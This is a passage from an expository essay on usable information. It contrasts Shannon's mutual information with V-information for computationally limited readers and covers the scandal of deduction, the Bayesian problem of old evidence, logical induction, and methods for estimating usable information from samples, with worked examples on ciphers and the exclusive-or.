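# Usable information under computational limits, and why the same data tell a more capable reader more

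## What does it mean for data to contain information?

Usable information is the information in data that a given reader can use to make better predictions. The reader may be a person, a program or a machine-learning model. Classical information theory, which began with Claude Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), instead measures the information available to a reader with unlimited computing power. The two quantities can differ greatly.

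Suppose an army intercepts an encrypted order naming the harbour that its enemy will attack. There are eight possible harbours, and the army's analysts have no reason to favour any of them. They know how the cipher works but lack the key, the secret setting that sender and recipient share. The order is long and the key is short, so only one key turns the ciphertext into sensible prose. A reader with unlimited computing power could try every key and read the order. If the cipher is strong, the analysts can't find the key before the war ends, so they learn nothing about which harbour the enemy will attack. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) start from a similar case in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* and point out that, by the classical measure, the encrypted messages still contain a lot of information about the opponent's plans.

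### Uncertainty as the score in a prediction game

The classical measure begins with uncertainty. If a quantity Y takes each value y with probability p(y), its entropy is

H(Y) = Σ p(y) log₂ (1/p(y)),

and the unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, the choice among eight equally likely harbours has 3 bits, and a foregone conclusion has none. Uneven odds lower the figure. Shannon gives the example of a source that emits four letters with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Its entropy is 1.75 bits per letter, where four equally likely letters would have 2. A code that spends one binary digit on the commonest letter, two on the next and three on each of the rare ones uses 1.75 digits per letter on average.

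The formula has a second interpretation that matters more here. Suppose a reader must assign a probability to every possible answer before seeing the true one. The reader's penalty, called the log-loss, is log₂(1/q), where q is the probability the reader gave to the true answer. The penalty is zero if the reader was certain of the true answer, 1 bit if q was one half, 6.6 bits if q was one in a hundred, and infinite if q was zero.

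A reader who knows the true odds can do no better, on average, than to report them. Van Rooyen (2025), in *On Experiments*, uses the standard term "proper loss" for a penalty with this property, and defines entropy in general as the lowest expected loss a decision maker can achieve. With log-loss, that minimum is Shannon's entropy. So if the harbour has 3 bits of entropy, the best possible player, knowing only the odds, loses 3 bits per round on average.

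Now let the reader see some data X before playing. The conditional entropy H(Y|X) is the average loss of the best player who has seen X:

H(Y|X) = Σ p(x) Σ p(y|x) log₂ (1/p(y|x)).

The mutual information is the improvement:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X).

For the intercepted order, H(Y) is 3 bits and H(Y|X) is zero, because the best player deciphers the text and names the harbour with certainty. The intercept therefore contains 3 bits of information about the harbour. Mutual information is never negative, and as *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) set out, it is zero only when X and Y are independent. It is also symmetric, so X contains as much information about Y as Y does about X.

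We use log-loss because counting correct guesses can overstate how much information gets through. In an example from Shannon, a channel transmits 1,000 binary digits per second, zeros and ones equally often, and noise flips one digit in a hundred. About 990 digits per second arrive correctly, but the channel conveys fewer than 990 bits per second because the recipient does not know which digits are wrong. Counting correct digits would also credit 500 bits per second to a channel of pure noise, where half the digits are right by chance and the recipient could do as well by tossing a coin.

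Log-loss gives the right answer in both cases. On receiving a 0, the best player assigns probability 0.99 to a transmitted 0 and 0.01 to a transmitted 1. The loss is 0.0145 bits when the received digit is correct and 6.64 bits when it is wrong, or 0.081 bits on average. Over a second, 81 of the 1,000 bits of uncertainty remain, so the channel has delivered 919. Overstating confidence at 99.9% would raise the average loss to 0.101 bits per digit. In the pure-noise case, the best player's loss is a full bit on every digit, so the channel has delivered no information.

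*Justification of Logarithmic Loss via the Benefit of Side Information* (Jiao, Courtade and colleagues, 2014) gives a deeper justification for using mutual information. It considers every way of scoring predictions and measures the benefit of data by how much they improve the best achievable score. It requires only that transforming the quantity being predicted, while keeping everything about it that bears on the data, not raise the measured benefit. The paper proves that mutual information is the only measure that meets this requirement, up to a choice of units, when the quantity has at least three possible values. Other measures also qualify when it has two.

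### Why processing adds nothing for an unlimited reader

Let Z be anything that a reader computes from X, with or without the help of coin tosses that have nothing to do with Y. Then

I(Z;Y) ≤ I(X;Y).

This is the data processing inequality: no computation on data can raise their mutual information with anything else.

Processing X into Z cannot raise the best possible score for predicting Y. A reader who has X can compute Z and then apply the best rule for predicting Y from Z. Together, these two steps are a rule for predicting Y from X, so the best score from X is at least as high as the best score from Z. This holds even with coin tosses, because the expected score of a rule that tosses coins is an average of the scores of rules that don't, and an average cannot exceed the best of them. If the processing is reversible, the two best scores are equal.

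This is the right result for Shannon's problem. An engineer designing a telephone line wants to know how much it can deliver to any receiver that anyone might ever build. A limit that assumed a poor receiver would be of little use, since a better receiver could exceed it. In the channel with 1% errors, no filter or decoder at the far end can raise the rate above 919 bits per second. Shannon observes that noise generally makes it impossible to reconstruct the message with certainty by "any operation on the received signal". The missing information must come from someone who can see both the original and the received digits and who sends corrections over a second line. That line needs a capacity of at least 81 bits per second to correct all but a tiny fraction of the errors. Xu and colleagues accept the inequality without reservation as a limit on communication, though they argue that it is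 a poor guide to machine learning.

### Where the unlimited reader enters

The phrase "best player" has been doing a lot of work. Written as a prediction game, the conditional entropy is

H(Y|X) = min over f of the average of log₂ (1/f(X)(Y)),

where f ranges over every function that turns data into probabilities for the answers. Jiao and colleagues allow any "measurable" function in the corresponding place in their definition. That condition keeps out mathematical pathologies, and it keeps out nothing for being slow.

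A function in this sense is a table with one row for each possible message, and each row holds the best probabilities for that message. For an intercept of 1,000 binary digits, the table has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ rows, or about 10³⁰¹, while the observable universe has something like 10⁸⁰ atoms. The minimum is calculated as if the table already existed, and it leaves out the work of compiling and consulting it. One row matches the intercepted order and gives the correct harbour a probability of 1. The intercept contains 3 bits about the harbour because such rows exist, even if nobody could ever fill them in.

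Under Shannon's definition, a machine that calculates the successive digits of π has an entropy of zero, because chance plays no part in its output. In principle, nobody needs a channel to transmit the digits, because a second machine at the receiving end could compute them. Shannon acknowledged that this "may be impractical", and that an engineer might then treat the digits as random. That is sensible, but his definitions don't account for such practical limits.

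More recent work criticises the assumption that observers have unlimited computing power. Xu and colleagues call it unrealistic, and their own measure, V-information, allows only the functions that a particular reader can use. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026), a paper about AI in fundamental physics, finds the same assumption behind two other classical measures, Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that outputs the data) and Fisher information (how sharply data pin down an unknown parameter). In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) go further and treat dependence on the observer as an essential property of information, so the same object can be random for one reader and structured for another with more computing power.

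### Two ways to get more from the same data

A reader can make better predictions from the same data either by computing more (or more cleverly) or by knowing more beforehand.

The computation needed to extract information from data depends on the method used. A simple substitution cipher replaces each letter of the alphabet with another, always the same one, which allows 26! keys, or about 4 × 10²⁶. In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), Shannon estimated that about 30 letters of ciphertext usually leave only one solution in sensible English. He also calculated that a machine testing one key every microsecond would need about 3 × 10¹² years to find the right one. (He rounded the number of keys down; 6 × 10¹² is closer.) Yet hobbyists solve these ciphers by hand, by counting letters, guessing that the most common one stands for E, and checking each guess against the rest of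 the text. Shannon calculated that a frequency count on 200 letters rules out all but about one key in 10¹². If every test could halve the remaining keys, about 88 tests would be enough.

The machine and the hobbyist can work from the same ciphertext, and both need the same knowledge of English, since even the machine has to check whether a decryption makes sense. They differ only in method. The hobbyist's method takes an afternoon, while the machine's would take several hundred times the age of the universe, but mutual information doesn't account for this difference.

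Background knowledge is another matter, and classical theory already has a place for it. Shannon remarks that the intended recipient of a cryptogram and the enemy cryptanalyst generally differ in one piece of knowledge, the key. To measure what X tells a reader who already knows K, one plays the game twice with K in hand, once without X and once with it:

I(X;Y|K) = H(Y|K) − H(Y|X,K).

This is the conditional mutual information. Jiao and colleagues extend their uniqueness result from the unconditional measure to this one.

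The smallest interesting case has three bits. Let Y and K be independent fair coin tosses, written as 0 or 1, and let X be their exclusive-or, which is 0 when Y and K agree and 1 when they differ.

| Y | K | X |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

A reader who sees only X = 0 is left with the first and last rows, and Y is 0 in one and 1 in the other. Seeing X = 1 leaves the two middle rows, with the same result. The best prediction is still fifty-fifty, the loss is still 1 bit, and I(X;Y) = 0. A reader who also knows K can work out Y exactly, because Y equals X when K is 0 and the opposite of X when K is 1. That reader's loss falls from 1 bit to zero, and I(X;Y|K) = 1 bit. This example is a one-bit instance of what Shannon called perfect secrecy.

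Even with unlimited computing power, a reader who has only X or only K learns nothing about Y, but anyone who has both knows Y. So a fact may bear on a question only for readers who know something else. For example, a stranger who reads a note saying "same place, an hour later" has no idea where the meeting is, but someone who was there last time knows where and when to go.

Computation and background knowledge can also substitute for each other, and the classical account of background knowledge also assumes an unlimited reader. In the harbour example, if the key by itself has no bearing on the choice of target, the intercept contains 3 bits about the harbour for an unlimited reader with or without the key. By this measure the key adds nothing, because the unlimited reader could have found it anyway, but for the analysts it adds all 3 bits. In the exclusive-or example, the key adds one bit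 for every reader, and no computer can replace it. Conditional mutual information thus fully counts knowledge that a reader could not have worked out, but does not count knowledge that a reader could have worked out given unlimited time, although real readers need both.

If how much data tell a reader depends on the reader, then a finding that some data are harmless is a finding about readers with particular computing power, methods and background knowledge. Its practical value depends on whether those are the readers who will get the data, now and later.

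## How can thinking alone make old data informative?

In principle, the analysts with the intercepted order could deduce the harbour from the evidence they already have. But the standard philosophical theories of information and rational belief cannot account for learning by deduction. They assume logical omniscience, which means that a reasoner already knows every consequence of what it knows, so it can learn only from observation.

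### The scandal of deduction

Rudolf Carnap and Yehoshua Bar-Hillel worked out the classical account of the information in a sentence in the early 1950s. On this account a sentence conveys information by ruling out possible states of the world, and the less probable it was beforehand, the more it conveys. In bits,

INF(P) = −log₂ Pr(P),

where Pr(P) is the prior probability of the sentence P. "The target is the third harbour" had a probability of 1/8, so it conveys 3 bits. A logical truth holds in every possible state, has a probability of 1 and conveys nothing.

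This measure works poorly for deduction. If a conclusion follows from some premises, the premises already rule out every state that the conclusion rules out, so anyone who accepts the premises gains 0 bits from the conclusion. By this measure, Euclid's theorems add no information to his axioms.

Carl Hempel accepted the result, writing in 1945 that the Pythagorean theorem adds nothing objectively new to the postulates behind it, though it may be psychologically new to us. The logician Jaakko Hintikka thought this absurd, and in 1973 he called it a "scandal of deduction". He asked what the point of logic and mathematics is if deduction gives us no new information in any sense.

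D'Agostino and Floridi (2008), in *The Enduring Scandal of Deduction*, consider a better defence from Wittgenstein, that perhaps we fail to see that a conclusion is already in the premises only because our notation is too compressed. A truth table spells everything out, with one row for each combination of true and false, and anyone can check whether the conclusion holds in every row where the premises do. But an argument with 100 elementary sentences needs 2¹⁰⁰ rows, or about 10³⁰. A theorem that Stephen Cook proved in 1971 makes a general shortcut unlikely, because a fast method for recognising logical truths of this simple kind would also give fast methods for a large class of problems for which no one has found any. In first-order logic, which adds "all" and "some", no mechanical procedure settles every case even with unlimited time.

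So the defence, much like Shannon's conditional entropy, relies on a table that nobody can write out. D'Agostino and Floridi conclude that a measure of information is of little use for reviewing what we know if nobody can feasibly calculate it.

### Surface information and depth

Hintikka's remedy was to use two measures of information. Hintikka explains in *Complexity of information extraction in logical semantics* that a sentence does not always show which possibilities it excludes, so some seem open when they are not. For example, a village where one villager, the barber, shaves exactly those villagers who don't shave themselves seems possible until someone asks whether the barber shaves himself. Surface information counts such possibilities as open until an inference eliminates them, while depth information excludes them from the start. A proof that exposes a hidden contradiction therefore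 increases surface information but does not change depth information.

Surface information is computable and depth information is not, since no procedure finds every hidden contradiction in first-order logic. Thinking can increase surface information, but only through certain inferences about relations, those that bring new individuals into the argument, as a geometrical proof may need an extra line. In propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if", the two measures coincide, so deduction again adds no information. Hintikka was content with that because a truth table eventually settles any propositional question, but D'Agostino and Floridi object that this may take longer than anyone has.

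D'Agostino and Floridi propose grading inferences by how much a reasoner has to assume along the way. Suppose a spy will leave by ferry or by train. If we know she isn't taking the ferry, we can conclude from the given information alone that she is taking the train. Suppose instead we know that ferry and train passengers both go through customs. To conclude that the spy will go through customs, we suppose that she takes the ferry, see what follows, drop the supposition, and then do the same for the train. Neither supposition is part of what we know. D'Agostino and Floridi call such temporary assumptions virtual information. They compare using them to proving that two mirror-image triangles are congruent by laying one on top of the other, which requires lifting a triangle out of the plane and turning it over. An inhabitant of a flat world would have to imagine a third dimension to follow the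 proof.

Inferences that need no virtual information form the bottom level of a hierarchy. At this level, a computer can check whether a conclusion follows in time proportional to the square of the problem's length. Each higher level allows suppositions to be nested one layer deeper. Every level has a procedure that runs in polynomial time, but higher levels take longer. With no limit on nesting, the hierarchy covers all of classical propositional logic. In *Semantic Information and the Trivialization of Logic*, D'Agostino (2013) describes the ideal agents of the standard view as something real agents can approximate more and more closely as their computational resources grow. D'Agostino and Larese (2023) extend the approach to first-order logic and find conceptual and technical difficulties in Hintikka's work.

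The hierarchy explains how the same premises can yield more to a reader with more computing power, but it measures how hard an inference is rather than how much the reader learns from it. If the intercepted order was encrypted with a key of 128 binary digits, the analysts could suppose a value for each digit in turn, which takes at most 128 nested suppositions and up to 2¹²⁸ combinations. The depth of nesting is the same whether they want to know the harbour, which gives them 3 bits of information, or only whether the attack comes before noon, which gives them at most 1 bit.

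### Mercury and the problem of old evidence

Logical omniscience causes a similar problem for theories of scientific evidence. In 1859 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported that Mercury's perihelion, the point of its orbit nearest the Sun, was advancing slightly faster than Newton's theory allowed. Later work put the excess at about 43 arcseconds per century, or roughly a hundredth of a degree. Astronomers proposed another planet inside Mercury's orbit to explain the excess, but according to *The Problem of Old Evidence*, such hypotheses were never confirmed. In November 1915 Einstein calculated the excess from his new theory of gravity, general relativity, and got 43 arcseconds. Physicists have counted Mercury among the best evidence for the theory ever since, even though the calculation used no new observations of the planet.

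The Bayesian account of evidence struggles with this case. A Bayesian reasoner gives each hypothesis H a probability P(H) and, on learning the evidence E, replaces it with

P(H|E) = P(H) × P(E|H) / P(E).

Evidence E supports a hypothesis H if P(H|E) is greater than P(H). In *Theory and Evidence* (1980), the philosopher Clark Glymour pointed out that evidence already known with certainty cannot meet this condition. By 1915 Einstein was certain of the anomaly, so P(E) = 1. A certain statement remains certain given any hypothesis with nonzero probability, so P(E|H) = 1 as well. Bayes' theorem then gives P(H|E) = P(H), which means the anomaly provides no support. By the same reasoning, Kepler's laws could not support Newton's theory, and centuries of earlier observations could not support Copernicus's.

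Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, divides Glymour's problem into two. The first is why Mercury's orbit still counts as evidence for relativity today, when it no longer changes anybody's mind. Garber is willing to say that it would raise our confidence if we had not already known about it. That answer doesn't help with the second, historical problem, which is what actually raised Einstein's confidence in 1915.

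According to Garber, Einstein learned that his theory entailed the anomaly. A logically omniscient Einstein would have seen this as soon as he wrote down the equations, and his initial confidence would already have reflected it, but the real Einstein had to do the calculation. He had reason to doubt that it would give the right answer, because in 1913 he and his friend Michele Besso had applied an earlier version of the theory to Mercury and got only 18 arcseconds. Garber agrees with Glymour that if a scientist builds a theory specifically to fit a known fact, and knows from the start that it will, the fit should not make the theory more credible.

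Garber's account has to let a rational person be unsure whether H entails E. The usual objection is that rational degrees of belief must be coherent, meaning that nobody could use them to set up a series of bets that loses in every possible state of the world. An entailment holds in every possible state, so anyone who bets against it is sure to lose. Garber replies that scientists use probability as a tool for particular problems, not as a model of an all-knowing reasoner. In a given problem, they can treat "H entails E" as a single unanalysed statement that might be true or false. Garber requires only that anyone certain of both H and the entailment also be certain of E, and proves that entailments can still have probabilities strictly between 0 and 1.

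He gives a numerical example in which E is certain throughout:

| | H entails E | H does not entail E |
|---|---|---|
| H is true | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| H is false | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The probability of H is at first 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. A scientist who discovers the entailment by reasoning, without new data, can discard the right-hand column, which raises the probability of H to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75.

The main weakness is that Garber shows only that discovering an entailment *can* raise confidence. If H and the entailment each still have probability 0.4, but the top left cell holds 0.06 instead of 0.3, then the neighbouring cells hold 0.34 each and the last holds 0.26. The same discovery now lowers the probability of H to 0.15. Garber's condition does not rule this out, because the condition holds automatically when E is already certain. The rise in confidence therefore came from the choice of initial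 probabilities. Garber acknowledges that historians would have to check whether the scientists in Glymour's cases had suitable initial probabilities, and says only that he expects the details to support him.

Stephan Hartmann and Branden Fitelson later looked for conditions under which confidence has to rise. Howson, in *Putting on the Garber Style? Better Not*, argues that their proposal and Garber's both fail, and that ordinary Bayesian theory already had a straightforward solution. Jefferys, in *Bayesians Can Learn from Old Data*, also denies that there was ever a real problem and attributes it to an elementary error by Glymour. We can ask how probable Mercury's anomaly would be under each theory if nobody had observed it yet, and by that measure the anomaly is strong evidence. But to answer, someone must first work out what the new theory predicts, and in 1915 that still had to be done.

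Glymour had a different complaint. He agreed that discovering a connection between theory and evidence is what matters, but he thought degrees of belief were secondary to the question of what kind of connection makes evidence relevant. That may be right for the philosophy of science. But when we measure what a reader gets from data, we are interested in the change in what the reader can predict.

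### Probabilities that change by thinking

Garber built on Ian Hacking's *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967). Hacking observed that a person can know one fact, know that it implies another, and still not know the second because she has never put the two together. If she gives even odds on whether 1,000,003 is prime, one side of the bet loses in every possible world, but she can't tell which side until she does the arithmetic. Hacking therefore judged her coherence against the possibilities she has not yet ruled out. Her probabilities can be reasonable and still change once she does a calculation. Garber similarly finds it absurd to call someone irrational for not knowing the first prime above a million, when we don't call someone irrational for not knowing how many books the Library of Congress holds.

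The statistician I. J. Good called a probability "evolving", and later "dynamic", if it can change through thinking or calculation without any new observation. His favourite example was computer chess. The rules and the position on the board already determine the result with best play, yet a program's estimate of White's chances changes as it searches further ahead.

If we permit such changes, we still have to say what they should be. Garber considers a simple rule under which a person who discovers that H entails E sets P(E|H) to 1 and then adjusts her other beliefs until they are coherent again. She could do this by raising P(H), lowering it or leaving it alone. In the Mercury case the rule has no effect, because P(E|H) was already 1.

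Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) offer a much more demanding standard in *Logical Induction*. They imagine a market in which every mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner posts prices each day, and the price of a share is the reasoner's probability for that statement, so 50 cents means 50%. Over time, a theorem prover settles one statement after another. Traders may buy or sell at the posted prices, using any strategy that a computer can carry out in polynomial time. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

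This rules out persistent, detectable mistakes. Suppose the reasoner keeps pricing statements of a certain type at 50 cents, even though an easily computed pattern shows that they are all true. A trader could buy one share a day and make 50 cents each time the theorem prover proved one of the statements. To prevent this, prices for later statements of that type must approach $1, often long before anyone could prove them individually. If no efficient method can find a pattern, the reasoner has to rely on frequencies. For digits of π too far out to calculate in time, the price of "this digit is a 7" should settle at around 10 cents, if these digits look random to every trader. Shannon's engineer reaches the same figure for the π machine by common sense. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that logical inductors come to have accurate beliefs about their own current beliefs, and they give an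 algorithm that meets the standard.

However, these results are about the long run, and they give no useful bound on how long that is. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) write in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* that logical inductors manage universal empirical induction "given enough time to think". One could replace the prices for the first billion days with nonsense and still have a logical inductor, because a trader can make only a finite profit from finitely many days of bad prices. We therefore can't use the standard to predict what a given reader will have worked out by next month.

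### From changing beliefs to bits

We can convert these changing probabilities into bits, but the result reflects the scientist's initial opinions and does not measure what she is able to work out. In Garber's table, finding out whether H entails E reduces the uncertainty about H by 0.26 bits on average. If we keep the probabilities of H and of the entailment at 0.4 each, the reduction can be anything from zero to 0.97 bits, depending on the joint probabilities in the table's cells.

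A reader can also become more certain by making a mistake. Suppose the analysts misread the cipher and put 99% on the wrong harbour, with the remaining 1% spread evenly over the other seven. Their uncertainty falls from 3 bits to about 0.1, but their penalty in the prediction game rises from 3 bits to 9.5, because they gave the true harbour a probability of only 1 in 700. To measure how many of the 3 bits these analysts can get from the intercept, we have to specify which prediction rules they can use and score those rules against the true answers, as Xu and colleagues do with V-information.

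## How is the information a limited reader can use defined and measured?

Xu and colleagues keep Shannon's prediction game and its log-loss, but limit the player to rules that a particular reader can use.

### The definition, tried on two bits

A prediction rule f takes a value of the data X and returns a probability for each possible answer Y. It must also return probabilities when it gets a blank, written ∅, in place of the data. A predictive family V is a set of such rules, for example all logistic regressions, or all possible settings of the weights in a particular neural network. The V-entropy is the best average loss in the family without the data, and the conditional V-entropy is the best with them:

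H_V(Y) = lowest average of log₂ (1/f(∅)(Y)) over all f in V,

H_V(Y|X) = lowest average of log₂ (1/f(X)(Y)) over all f in V.

V-information is the improvement:

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X).

For example, let A and B be independent fair bits and Y their exclusive-or. This is the earlier exclusive-or table with its columns renamed, except that the reader now has both bits it needs. The mutual information between the pair (A, B) and Y is 1 bit.

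A logistic reader given A and B computes a score s = w₁A + w₂B + c, with any choice of weights, and reports 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) as the probability that Y is 1. Given a blank input instead, it can report any fixed probability, so its best loss without the data is 1 bit.

| A | B | AB | Y | Score from A and B | Score from A, B and AB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | c | −10 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | w₂ + c | 10 |
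| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | w₁ + c | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ + c | −10 |

To predict Y well, the reader needs high scores in the two middle rows, where Y is 1, and low scores in the first and last. But the two middle scores add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2c, and so do the two outer ones, so it can't meet both requirements. With w₁ = w₂ = 2 and c = −1, it gives the right answer a probability of 73% in each of the first three rows but only 5% in the last. Although it favours the right answer in three of the four rows, its average loss is 1.44 bits, worse than the 1 bit it would get by always giving each answer 50%. No other weights do better than 1 bit either, so H_V(Y|A,B) is 1 bit and the V-information is zero.

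Next, we give the reader the product AB as a third input. The score 20A + 20B − 40AB − 10 gives the last column of the table, and the average loss drops to about 0.00007 bits. Larger weights bring the loss as close to zero as we like, but never to zero. The formal definition therefore uses an infimum, the value that the losses approach, where we wrote "lowest". The V-information is now 1 bit.

Xu and colleagues require predictive families to satisfy one condition, which they call optional ignorance. If any rule in the family ever outputs the probabilities P, the family must also contain a rule that outputs P whatever it receives, so the reader can always ignore the data. Suppose a reader sees only A, which by itself has no bearing on Y, and has a single rule that predicts fifty-fifty when the input is blank and otherwise puts 90% on Y being equal to A. Seeing A raises this reader's average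 loss from 1 bit to 1.74, so A would carry −0.74 bits of information. Under optional ignorance, the family must also include the rule "always fifty-fifty", which brings the V-information back to zero.

In general, the condition ensures that V-information is never negative and that it is zero when X and Y are independent. A logistic reader meets it by setting w₁ and w₂ to zero, and most neural networks can do something similar. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) gives an exception: a network whose first layer is frozen at random values. That layer mixes the inputs, so the network can't ignore one and use another.

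### Two familiar special cases

If V contains every function, the best rule reports the true conditional probabilities, and V-information is Shannon's mutual information.

Linear regression is another special case. Suppose Y is a number, and each rule predicts it with a bell curve centred on a linear function of X, with variance fixed at 1/2. With natural logarithms, the log-loss is the squared error plus a constant, which cancels when we subtract. V-information is then the variance of Y minus the mean squared error of the best linear prediction. This equals the variance of Y multiplied by R², the fraction of that variance that the regression explains.

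The regression's V-information depends on the units of measurement. If heights have a variance of 50 cm² and the regression explains 60% of it, the V-information is 30 nats (a nat is 1.44 bits), but with heights in metres it would be 0.003 nats. If the heights and the predictor jointly follow a bell curve, their mutual information is 0.46 nats in any units. The V-information in centimetres is much larger because this reader's curve has a standard deviation of 0.7 cm, a tenth of the real one, so its losses without the data are enormous. V-information is a portion of the mutual information only if the family can report the true base rates of the answers, as the logistic reader can.

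### How processing makes information usable

The logistic reader went from 0 bits to 1 without any new data. AB is a function of A and B, so the mutual information with Y was 1 bit all along. We can say that the same reader received better-prepared data or that a more capable reader received the same data, and the figure is the same, because multiplying A by B and then applying a logistic rule is itself a prediction rule. (Whether a larger family always has more V-information is another matter.)

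Hewitt and colleagues give an example from language. If we replace each sentence with a unique serial number, the numbers have as much mutual information with any property of the sentences as a good language model's internal representations do, even though the representations are easier to work from.

Hewitt and colleagues also measured how usable information changes across the layers of RoBERTa, a language model with an input layer and twelve further layers. They trained a linear reader on each layer to tell positive sentences from negative ones. The reader's loss was 0.643 bits at the input layer, 0.462 at the seventh and 0.583 at the twelfth. RoBERTa computes each layer from the one before, so no later layer can have more mutual information with the sentiment than the input layer has. But the first seven layers made another 0.18 bits usable to a linear reader, and the last five made two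 thirds of that unusable again.

V-information also depends on direction, as the arrow in I_V(X→Y) indicates. When the logistic reader predicts the pair (A, B) from Y, it starts with a loss of 2 bits because the four possible pairs are equally likely. Seeing Y = 1 leaves 01 and 10, while Y = 0 leaves 00 and 11. A linear score for each pair is enough to express this, so the loss falls to 1 bit. The reader therefore gets 1 bit about (A, B) from Y, even though it gets none about Y from (A, B).

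Mutual information is symmetric because the unlimited reader can turn one prediction into the other with Bayes' theorem. Applying the theorem to the logistic reader's backward rule gives the exclusive-or, which is not among that reader's forward rules. Xu and colleagues point to a more important case from cryptography, where some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to invert. A reader limited to fast computation learns far more about such a function's output from its input than about the input from the output.

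In one experiment, Xu and colleagues tried to recover the order of frames in short videos of moving digits. In one set of videos the digits moved deterministically, so mutual information was the same for every pair of frames and could not be used to sort them. Usable information, measured with a neural network as the predictive family, was generally higher between frames close together in time than between distant ones. The method recovered the order for frames less than nine steps apart.

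### Does V-information violate the data processing inequality?

Xu and colleagues describe their measure as "in violation of the data processing inequality", and Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021) agree in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*. Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024), including Ethayarajh, say in *Data Checklist* that there is no violation, because computing a feature makes existing information more usable but creates no new information. Frey and Ethayarajh (2026) return to the word "violates" in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*.

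The inequality is a theorem about mutual information, and none of these papers contradicts it. The same statement about V-information can fail when the reader can't do a step the proof relies on, which is to compute Z from X before applying the best rule for Z. The logistic reader can't do this because it can't multiply A by B. If doing the processing and then applying any rule in V always gives another rule in V, the proof works and the processing can't raise V-information.

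Zhang and colleagues are right about the theorem, but Xu and colleagues are also right that it gives a limited reader no reason to leave the data unprocessed. The theorem still implies that if a family can report the true base rates, its V-information from processed data can't exceed the mutual information in the original data, and no feature could give the logistic reader more than 1 bit about Y. *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017), an introduction to the field, says that processing can make computations tractable but can't replace "sufficient, salient data".

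A blogger, lydianottingham, raises a different objection, while professing high uncertainty about it, that the choice of processing function can itself add information. One target is a counterexample in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (Pimentel and Cotterell, 2021), where the data are random counts and the processing subtracts the distribution's true mean, which the reader does not know, from each count. The processed data are more useful to the reader, but only because the function contains the mean. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* makes this precise for a version of mutual information that applies to individual strings. Processing with a program q can raise it by at most K(q) plus a constant, where K(q) is the length of the shortest program equivalent to q.

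I_V(X→Y) doesn't account for where the function came from. RoBERTa's layers were trained on a lot of other text, so some of the 0.18 bits about sentiment may come from that text. The objection is weak for the product AB, because multiplication is a very short program that contains no facts about the bits. For decryption, the objection's force depends on the program. A program that tries every key relies on computation alone and will never finish, while one with the key built in finishes at once because somebody supplied the key. V-information doesn't distinguish the extra computation in the first program from the background knowledge in the second.

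### Estimating it from a sample

In practice we have examples and do not know the true odds. The direct estimate, written Î_V, applies the definition to a sample of N examples, with sample averages in place of true averages. Xu and colleagues prove a guarantee for it. Suppose that the logarithms of the probabilities the rules report all lie between −C and C. Then, with probability at least 1 − 2δ,

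|I_V − Î_V| ≤ 4R_N + 2C √(2 ln(1/δ)/N).

R_N is the family's Rademacher complexity, which measures how closely its log-probabilities can match N random plus and minus signs, or roughly how easily the family fits noise. R_N typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, as the second term does, so halving the guaranteed error takes about four times as many examples.

Suppose C is 5 bits, so no rule gives any answer a probability below 1/32, and δ is 0.025, for 95% confidence. With 100,000 examples, the second term alone is 0.09 bits. With 1,000, it is 0.86 bits, so the bound is nearly useless if the answer has an entropy of 1 bit. Still, mutual information is harder to estimate when the data have many dimensions. Xu and colleagues mention one popular estimator that can't return more than the logarithm of its batch size, which is 6 bits for batches of 64 examples.

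The direct estimate tends to be too high because it uses the rule that fits the sample best, and that rule also fits some of the noise. For example, if a sample has four pairs with four different values of X, and the family contains every possible table, the best table gets all four answers right even if X has nothing to do with Y. Ghosh and Motani (2025), in *Ordered V-information Growth*, show that the bias is upward even for simple families such as shallow neural networks. To correct it, they make a second estimate on pairs in which X and Y are independent, and subtract it from the first. But a family flexible enough to fit anything scores as high on the independent pairs as on the real ones, so the subtraction removes too much. They therefore repeat the calculation with increasingly complex families and take the largest difference.

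Ethayarajh and colleagues use a simpler method. They train one copy of a model to predict the answers from the inputs and another to predict them from an empty string, so the second copy can learn little beyond how common each answer is. Their estimate of usable information is the difference between the two copies' average log-loss on examples that neither was trained on.

With this method, overfitting lowers the estimate. Ethayarajh and colleagues applied it to SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Four language models had similar estimates for the first three passes through the training data. The estimates then diverged and declined, reaching their lowest by the tenth pass, although accuracy had barely dropped. The models still gave the right answers the highest probability, but it was lower than before. Too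 little training data would also lower the estimate, so Ethayarajh and colleagues checked that 80% of the SNLI training set gave about the same figure as all of it.

A low estimate can mean that the data contain little the family could use or that the training went badly. Frey and Ethayarajh acknowledge that training a large language model is not guaranteed to find the best rule in its family. Noise also matters when the true value is near zero, and Zhang and colleagues treat anything below 0.01 bits as zero.

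### Single examples and background knowledge

The two trained models also give a figure for each example. Let g be the model trained on blanks and g′ the one trained on real inputs. Ethayarajh and colleagues define the pointwise V-information of an input x with answer y as

PVI(x→y) = log₂ g′(x)(y) − log₂ g(∅)(y).

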